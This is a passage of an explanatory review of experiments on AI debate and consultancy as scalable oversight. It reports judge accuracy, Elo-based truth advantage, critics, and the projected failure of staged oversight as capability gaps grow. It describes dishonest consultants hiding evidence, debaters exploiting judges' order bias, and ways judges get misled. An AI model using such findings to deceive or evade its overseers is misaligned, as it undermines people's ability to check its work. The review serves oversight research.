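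For the human trials, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges, selecting those who agreed with one another and gave good explanations. They did not consider accuracy in the selection, because an overseer of a very capable AI would have no answer key. In the final experiment, these judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo, and each argument was the best of 16 versions.

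| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A judge who guessed would score 50%, and a model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between those scores.

Much of the improvement over no help may come just from seeing parts of the story. Consultancy is a better comparison because consultants quote from the story too. Human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the same margin as in Michael and colleagues' study. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar difference for factual claims about COVID-19, which people judged correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy.

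The benefit of debate depends heavily on hiding the story from the judge. Khan and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that the kind of judge also matters, which the next section covers.

### One rating for the truth and another for falsehood

The table compares debate with other ways of informing a judge. To find out whether more persuasive debaters produce better verdicts, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

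$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

Debaters with equal ratings each win half the time. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best matched the tournament results, with Claude 2.1 without selection fixed at zero. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions was rated 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same selection was rated −60.

A single rating mixes debates in which the model defended the right answer with debates in which it defended the wrong one. Khan and colleagues therefore also gave each debater a correct rating $E^C$ and an incorrect rating $E^I$. When a debater faces its own copy, one copy has the correct rating and the other has the incorrect one, so the probability that the right answer wins is

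$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

The gap between the two ratings expresses the debater's truth advantage. With no gap, the judge does no better than guessing. A gap of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives 76%, about what the model judge achieved in the table. Human judges' 88% would correspond to a gap of nearly 350.

A debater can become much more persuasive without this gap changing. Suppose one debater is rated 50 when it argues for the correct answer and −50 when it argues for the wrong one, and another is rated 250 and 150. The second would win about three-quarters of the debates between them. But both have a gap of 100, so a judge would be right 64% of the time when either debates a copy of itself. If the second debater's ratings were 250 and 200, it would be even more persuasive, but the judge would be right less often.

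The claim that persuasive debaters help judges could have turned out false, but it held in Khan and colleagues' tournament. Debaters with higher overall ratings had larger gaps, and when they argued against their own copies, the judge chose the right answer more often. The same was true when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues called this only "weak evidence" that debate between ideal debaters would bring out the truth.

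### The opposite result in consultancy

Best-of-$N$ sampling made consultants more persuasive too, but it made their judges less accurate. Since a consultant defends the right answer half of the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_C + 1 - w_I\right),$$

where $w_C$ is how often the consultant wins when it is right and $w_I$ is how often it wins when it is wrong. A consultant who always won would leave the judge with exactly 50%. Short of that, selection can help or harm the judge, depending on which of the two win rates rises faster. In the experiment it was $w_I$.

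Khan and colleagues think this happened because training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, which left more room to improve at the latter. Selecting for approval also gave the consultant a chance to find deceptive approaches. When the human judges got a consultancy wrong, it was usually because a dishonest consultant had avoided the passages that would have exposed it, and questioning failed to bring them out.

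The same method of selecting arguments therefore had opposite effects, depending on whether the judge heard an opponent. If persuasiveness helped judges only by making good reasons easier to understand, it should have helped them in consultancy too. The results support making models more persuasive only where someone equally capable will answer them, not in ordinary conversations with users.

### What made a debater persuasive

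The better debaters in the tournament mostly used evidence better. They gave more and longer verified quotations, and GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than the weaker models did. Best-of-$N$ sampling increased the number of verified quotations for every model Khan and colleagues examined. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

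Khan and colleagues tested how much the rest of the argument contributed. In one version, the debaters could write prose but had no system for verifying quotations, and the model judge became less accurate because the wrong side could lie more easily. In another, they could present only quotations, and the judge became much more accurate than in the ordinary debates. Allowing any explanation seems to have helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers had likewise benefited from snippets but not from arguments.

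The most severe limit on persuasion in the study, a ban on debaters using their own words, improved the judge's verdicts, which is a problem for the argument from debate. The debaters still tried to persuade through their choice of quotations, but they could no longer explain, interpret or appeal to the judge. The ban may not help on every subject, because a line from a story can often settle a question about the story, whereas a line from a long proof means little to a judge without an explanation. Khan and colleagues let debaters use their own words in the main experiment because this made the debates easier for people to read and closer to how people would use such systems.

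Khan and colleagues also had to make the model judge's instructions stricter before it began to discount unverified quotations. Under their early instructions, it believed these as readily as verified ones. Without verified quotations, they expect that a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The debates also needed a rule on length. In a smaller tournament, debaters who wrote 300 words had higher ratings than the same models writing 100, partly because the judge tended to prefer longer arguments even when they were worse. Debaters in the main tournament therefore competed to be persuasive under rules that kept them from making up for weak evidence with invented quotations or extra length.

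### Persuasion, ability and selection

The best predictor of a debater's rating was the model it was built on. GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by a wide margin, but it was also better at reading a long story, following instructions and noticing a contradiction in the opponent's case, any of which could have helped the judge. The tournament's 20 debaters came from only four models, so the overall correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy may largely be a correlation between general ability and accuracy.

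Comparing versions of the same model with different amounts of selection partly avoids this problem, because the model's underlying ability stays the same. When Khan and colleagues looked separately at the best-of-$N$ versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with persuasiveness. This is better evidence that selecting for approval can help. But selection also increased the number of verified quotations, so the result doesn't show that presenting the same evidence more convincingly would have affected accuracy.

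The benefit also depended on which model chose the arguments. In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both chose the arguments and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base, an earlier version not trained for use as an assistant, chose the arguments instead, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts became less accurate and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' different preferences. But GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so it may just have been poor at choosing arguments.

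Best-of-$N$ sampling is also a fairly weak way of optimising a debater. It selects from arguments the model would occasionally write anyway, so it can't produce a tactic the model would never have tried. Even here, the gains stopped growing after about 16 versions. Reinforcement learning, which the original proposal for debate relies on, changes the model itself and can reward a successful trick repeatedly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters this way, so its results more directly test what would happen if developers rewarded models for persuading a judge.

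### Models that would rather not lie

Because their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, these models sometimes conceded when defending the wrong answer, even after being told not to. Claude 2.1 also occasionally refused on ethical grounds to improve an argument. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of the consultants' instructions could make the consultants concede on an extra 3% of questions.

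Concessions make debate look better than it is. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would be right every time, but the result wouldn't show how well debate works with a model that is willing to deceive. To avoid this, Khan and colleagues used the debaters' ratings rather than the judge's accuracy to guide improvements to their instructions, since a debater who concedes loses rating points. They also chose wrong answers that were easy to defend with real quotations. In the interactive debates, where a human judge could ask questions, they told the debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". On other sets of questions, including general-knowledge exams, they couldn't stop the models from conceding.

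These measures may not have removed all of the bias. A model can argue half-heartedly without conceding, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. Part of the truth advantage in the tournament could therefore be an advantage for whatever the model already believed, which was usually correct because the debaters could read the story. That part would favor the wrong answer if a model was mistaken, and it would disappear if a model had no reluctance to defend something it knew to be false.

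A general reluctance to lie would explain why debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the right answer, but it less obviously explains why the gap grew with selection. Selection discards half-hearted arguments and near-concessions, so on its own it should help the wrong side catch up, as it did in consultancy. In debate the right side gained more, which favours Khan and colleagues' interpretation that a stronger opponent makes lies harder to sustain. Comparisons between models are less clear, because a more capable model may also be surer which answer is right and hold back more when defending the other one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not yet show whether debate would work with deceptive models.

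### How much the human judges add

The trend across 20 debaters comes entirely from model judges. Human judges in the main experiment saw only one debater, GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 versions. Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates between copies of two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. As the theory predicts, people were less accurate with these than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated Claude 2.1 about 140 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo. They were noticeably more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo than with Claude 2.1, though the gap in ratings was only about 60 points. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

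Their preliminary trials add another reason for caution. Over several weeks, they showed people debates between different versions of GPT-4, starting with no selection for persuasive arguments and gradually adding more. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, and the final, most heavily optimised debaters scored 88%. Each trial used new questions, so the trials could easily have missed small improvements. Still, the human results show little sign that selecting more persuasive arguments from the same model made judges more accurate.

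Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were also no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. With model judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and the weakest judge became less accurate in longer debates. Since the debaters do not respond to each other in the opening round, a good part of the benefit may come from seeing the best evidence for both answers side by side. To separate this from the effect of rebuttal, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a comparison in which a judge reads one consultant's case for each answer.

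### Why judges still got answers wrong

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer and recorded what went wrong. A mistake could have several causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **In debates** | | |
| The correct side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed or misread something important | 38% | 25% |
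| The correct side did not properly answer its opponent | 21% | 26% |
| **In consultancies** | | |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% |

When the correct side lost, it was most often because it argued badly. Typically, the debater failed to quote a sentence from the story that would have settled the question, or repeated an old quotation instead. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, rather than the judges, limited accuracy. If so, better debaters should lead to fewer mistakes in debate, while better consultants would be even harder to catch.

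These figures are some of the best evidence in favor of capable debaters, though the skill debaters lacked was mainly finding the right passage and using it at the right moment. The earlier study's figures also rest on few cases, because its judges got only about two dozen debates wrong.

Another problem is that this analysis covers only debates that the correct side lost, so that side's failings are bound to stand out. The researchers did not do the same analysis of the debates that judges got right. Judges may have got some of those right only because the wrong side missed a good lie or a misleading quotation, which more skilled debaters would find. Michael and colleagues accept that their judges' high accuracy may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters, and that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never discovered. They suggest putting debaters under much stronger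 pressure to win, to reveal any such strategies.

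## For which judges and questions does debate raise accuracy?

Khan and colleagues' judges answered questions about a story they could not read, so debaters who quoted from it were bound to tell them something new. An overseer of advanced AI, however, will often have all the evidence but find it too difficult to assess. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps in that case too.

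### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The Google DeepMind team took 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three of these, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others covered subjects such as arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, with no hidden text, and the last had questions about images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides for three rounds, and four models of different ability acted as judges.

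Debate beat consultancy with randomly assigned sides on every kind of question. Each judge also answered the questions alone, and debate did less well against this stricter comparison.

| Judge | Debate when an article was hidden | Debate when no text was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
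| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters. The two judges of intermediate ability are the closest to real oversight, and debate gave them little or no benefit when no article was hidden from them. On image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference. Even when debate helped, every judge did better by reading the article itself.

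Part of the problem may be that developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. One hypothesis is that a little training in judging would help. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not help and often made it less accurate, perhaps because the judge then relied on its own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'.

### Stronger debaters made less difference

Kenton and colleagues also repeated Khan and colleagues' comparison of debaters, using five debaters and opening statements only. When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, and the truth advantage grew. On the other text questions, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, judges' accuracy changed little, and the truth advantage did not grow.

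In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose each argument by best-of-$N$ sampling from four versions. Judges were not substantially less accurate without this selection, or with one round of debate instead of three. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, since the selection was meant to imitate training. Choosing from four versions is weak selection, even by Khan and colleagues' standards. But the second premise of the argument from debate, that more persuasive debaters make debate work better, is best supported for questions where the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks.

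### When the model picks its own answer

Outside experiments, a model usually argues for an answer it has chosen. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by keeping only the sessions in which a model was assigned the answer it would have given. Those answers were right 88% of the time on questions with a hidden article, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on the image questions.

A judge who heard only the consultant tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Whether this raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that adding an opponent leads the judge to catch 40 more of every 100 wrong answers and reject 10 more of every 100 right ones. If the model is right 88% of the time, catching more wrong answers adds 4.8 percentage points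 to accuracy, but rejecting more right ones subtracts 8.8. At these rates, debate would improve accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 20% of the time.

In the experiment, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant than with a debate when the article was hidden. But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for training, because a judge who approves a model's mistakes will reward them, and the model will make them more often. Debate is more useful for preventing this than one would expect from overall accuracy.

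### People judging unfamiliar science

People may benefit from debate even where model judges do not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) describes five experiments with 507 participants in total. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as both debaters and had no hidden text to quote. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft.

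For each topic, the researchers wrote a true general view, a false one, and ten pairs of more specific statements. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the technology was not viable. Participants said which general view they held, chose one of the specific statements, read three rounds of debate about it, and chose again. About half of them held the false general view.

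Among 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, the number of right answers rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, the number of right answers fell from 41 to 39. Confidence rose more in the consultant group, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

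The debates seem to have helped people tell the true statement from the false one. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would also have risen if the debates had just confused people into guessing again, but then about half of the 38 people who started out right would have switched, and only four did. The final accuracy was modest. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, so the improvement within the debate group is the stronger evidence.

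Most of that improvement came from people who held the false general view. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who held the true view. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. If debates correct the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer, an overseer would not need a new debate for every question. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%. The study suggests that the benefit carries over, since they did about as well as people who answered the question debated. But the groups were small, so similar scores are weak evidence of equal effects.

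### Keeping the debaters apart

The researchers had to add a rule to make the debaters disagree. Without it, honesty training, which had led some of Khan and colleagues' debaters to concede, might also have led a debater defending a false statement to move towards the truth until both sides were making the same claims in different words. In the supersonic example, that debater could have admitted that Concorde carried passengers and then defended some harmless reading of the sentence about exploratory research, leaving the judge no real dispute to settle.

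Each debater therefore had to argue consistently from the general view behind its statement, even if this conflicted with its knowledge. The debater with the false statement had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate, it argued that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist.

Training a model to be honest can therefore interfere with assigned-side debate even if it doesn't make the model less able to persuade. A proposer that gives its own answer would not need such a rule.

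The rule may also have made the false side easier to beat. Without it, someone trying to deceive a judge about supersonic flight could concede that Concorde flew and tell a smaller lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* acknowledges that using fixed, assigned statements measures how debate performs on average, not when a debater can choose the most effective falsehood.

### The same topics with model judges

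The researchers also gave debates on these topics to eight language models. In the simplest version, each model chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
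| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so its decline after debate was not due to having two debaters.

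Gemma's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Training a debater with such a judge would partly reward it for speaking first. Showing each debate in both orders evens out the advantage, but when the two verdicts conflict, the developer can't tell which is right. Separately, a debater might learn to exploit a judge's preferences deliberately.

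To imitate people with mistaken views, the researchers told some judge models to hold the false general belief. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because each judge was told both to answer from its assigned belief and to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They may partly reflect how different models handle conflicting instructions.

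### More judges

If people make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should cancel out some of those mistakes. The researchers tested this by sorting existing participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority voting gave the right answer for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. That is only two more correct groups than under majority voting (47 rather than 45), so it is weak evidence that weighting is better.

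People's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. After a debate, they were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or above. An overseer could choose to act only on verdicts at that confidence level, but these made up just over a quarter of the total.

When groups discussed the debate before giving a final answer, accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but people became more confident.

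Discussion sometimes made model judges less accurate. When the researchers required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. These scores are low because the researchers had given some copies in each panel the false belief. Judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and in panels of identical models, those who were right gave way somewhat more often than those who were wrong. Seven judges were no more reliably accurate than three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, but the study changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated.

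### Judges with strong opinions

More people have firm views about COVID-19 than about lab-grown embryo models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied 68 participants, half of whom held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half of whom were sceptical of those views. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources, and the participants could question them between rounds.

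In this study, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in consultancies, leaving debate ten points ahead. The two groups of participants also responded differently.

| Participants' views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

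A single consultant also helped sceptics, and the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant for them. Debate had a large advantage among people with mainstream views, mainly because an opponent kept them from abandoning correct answers. They went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued against a mainstream participant's correct answer, the participant still gave it at the end only 39.5% of the time.

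Models told to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of particular participants judged 78.5% of the debates correctly, compared with 69.8% for a model without a persona and 70.1% for the participants themselves. That study also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so its evidence about people is limited to COVID-19. In the 2026 study, the larger models with assigned beliefs averaged only 51% to 61% accuracy after a debate.

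### When the judge can check a few facts

Letting the judge check what debaters say can help, as Khan and colleagues' verified quotations did, but a small experiment reported on an online forum in 2026 found that a few checks can lower accuracy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional continents, using a page-long description that the judge could not read. In some debates, the judge could ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions about the description.

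| Checks allowed | Strong judge fooled | Weak judge fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The strong judge's mistakes usually came from misleading answers by the checking model. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the checking model answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The weak judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and gave that debater credit for it.

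A better checking model would prevent some of these errors. The strong judge made no mistakes in 39 debates when it was allowed 20 questions. Khan and colleagues' system checked every quotation, so a debater could not benefit from the judge's choice of what to verify. A judge limited to a few checks has to pick out the facts that matter, and it may need the debaters' help to do so.

### A widening gap in ability

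These judges faced debaters at most moderately more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They rated language models separately as judges and as debaters, then compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth, neither the debater's nor the judge's ability made much difference. Engels and colleagues find this promising, because a model trained specially for oversight might stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But judges also did no better with more capable debaters, which does not fit well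 with Khan and colleagues' finding.

One way to oversee a much stronger model is to proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. If stage $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If three stages each work 80% of the time, all three would work only 51% of the time. Fewer stages mean fewer chances to fail, but each one has to bridge a larger gap. Engels and colleagues used their ratings to estimate the best number of stages for debate and for three other tests of oversight, such as finding malicious code hidden in a program.

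At a gap of 400 points, users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rate at this gap was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other tests. Debate's rate is much higher only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other tests. Debate improves on guessing by an estimated less than two percentage points at this gap, and the benefit shrinks as the gap grows.

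This rough projection extends straight lines fitted to today's models, which followed instructions to deceive but had no training in deception. It also assumes that the stages are independent, so the real figure could be worse if one compromised overseer made the next more likely to fail.

### Conditions that recur

Debate helped most when the debaters could tell the judge something it did not know. In some experiments the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, in others they had scientific references, and in the 2026 study with people they had only what they had learned in training. When a capable judge already knew most of the answers, debate usually changed little and sometimes did harm. Elasky and colleagues found a related condition, that the critic has to be better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

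The judge also needs to be capable enough to use the arguments. Gemma 7B gained nothing even from debates about a hidden article, and the smallest judges in the 2026 study were swayed by which argument came first. Debate therefore seems to work best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate, so that the debaters can inform the judge and the judge can still follow them. People gained from Claude Opus 4.5's debates despite knowing much less than the model about the topics, but those debates consisted of 100-word arguments about simple facts. The same people might be unable to follow a dispute about a long piece of research.

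Debate improves on consultancy more consistently than it improves on letting the judge decide alone. An overseer who would otherwise have to rely on one possibly dishonest model therefore has good reason to add an opponent, but the case is weaker if the judge could answer unaided. Before relying on debate, developers could test whether it helps by comparing the judge's accuracy with and without a debate on questions whose answers experts have already established. If the debates made no difference, making those debaters less persuasive would do little harm to oversight on questions of that kind.

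## Does the judge need a persuasive debater or an accurate critic?

A debater who wins may be using several abilities, which the argument from debate treats as a single persuasive skill. Suppose a program should print 1 when someone enters 0, but it prints 4. Fault-finding is noticing the error. Clear explanation is telling the judge which number to try and working through the calculation, so the judge can check the claim. Rhetoric is anything that makes the judge more likely to agree without making the claim easier to check, such as a confident tone, repetition or flattery. All three can raise a debater's persuasiveness score.

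If oversight needs only fault-finding and clear explanation, developers could suppress rhetoric without weakening debate.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate that relies heavily on finding faults. They used 976 programming-contest problems, where a solution is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and then produce a new grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution but was less capable than the debaters. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

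The stronger model in each pairing acted as both proposer and critic, and the critic could agree with the solution. After two rounds of discussion, the judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. On the programming problems, the critic was told it would win by assessing the solution correctly, so it had no reason to attack a correct solution. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

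Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is 75% accurate but has caught no errors. An F1 score measures how well a judge handles one label, either "correct" or "incorrect":

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right uses of the label}}{2 \times \text{right uses} + \text{wrong uses} + \text{missed uses}}.$$

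Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge that approves everything gets 86% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 43%.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
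| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67%, 53% |

The three large gains came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. Wrongful rejections did not rise. But in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment, adding an opponent made judges reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. This may be because that opponent always had to disagree, although the models and tasks also differed.

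The figure for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to construct its own test of the solution. When they removed these and similar instructions, macro-F1 rose from 69.2% to 77.4% in consultancy but only from 83.3% to 84.7% in debate, cutting debate's benefit to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so those gains might shrink as well.

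### Why two pairings gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. A more persuasive critic could not have fixed this, because the judge would have scored about the same as it did alone even if it had adopted the critic's opinion every time. In the other three pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own, so a more accurate critic could have helped more than a more persuasive one. Those critics' most common mistake was to miss a flaw and agree with a wrong solution.

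A further test by Elasky and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the arguments from the Qwen programming debates but replaced the judge with the model that had played the debaters. The benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better in consultancy, so it had less to gain from the critic.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read judges' responses and record whether the judges had done any work of their own, such as tracing the program or inventing a test. The percentages in the table cover only correct verdicts, and no human reviewed Claude's labels. Checking fell sharply in the gpt-oss pairing once a critic joined, as the judge began to defer to the debaters. But both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how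 much checking matters on its own. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful ones used the most capable models.

The experiment shows that a critic's accuracy matters when it argues in good faith. None of these critics was trying to deceive the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same judges would resist one that was. That case matters because developers who could always trust the critic could use its opinion without a judge.

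### One critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates without the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment. This made no measurable difference to macro-F1. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems.

In the weakest pairing, the later speeches led the judge, Qwen3-4B, to switch from rejecting to approving 104 of 988 solutions and from approving to rejecting 28. Its error rate barely changed, so the extra argument persuaded the judge without making its verdicts more accurate. A second consultant did not substitute for a critic either. When two proposers each defended their own solution, macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

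These results don't show that rebuttals are useless in general. A judge can trace a short program in one go, so a single critique can show exactly where it fails. In the theory of debate, many rounds are meant for claims too large to check this way. Elasky and colleagues also measured only the judge's verdicts, and they note that later speeches might be useful for training debaters.

### A correct objection still has to be believed

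Defenders of persuasive debaters can reply that an accurate critic doesn't help if the judge doesn't believe it, as happened in one of the gpt-oss debates. The program should have printed 1 for an input of 0 but printed 4. The critic identified the input and the correct answer, but wrongly gave the program's actual output as 0. The judge responded with a table listing a special rule for zero that the program didn't have, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

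A more forceful critic might have made the judge look at the code again. But a judge that believes critics more readily will also believe them when they are wrong. In another debate, a critic claimed that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. It traced the calculation in detail but left out a step that reduced a counter. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same account. Critics raised false objections on 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems, compared with at most 1.7% of the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think the difference arises because a judge can check a false rule against several worked examples, whereas a false account of a program looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run it.

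A good explanation therefore has to do more than look clear and detailed. In one programming debate, the critic's explanation worked because it gave the judge something specific to test. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples in the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, came up with a three-node case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

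Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that can be shown to be false if the critic is wrong. They also suggest asking the judge to name the check that would best settle the disagreement. Both measures would make a correct objection more believable without making the judge more trusting in general.

### Arguments that read better but lose

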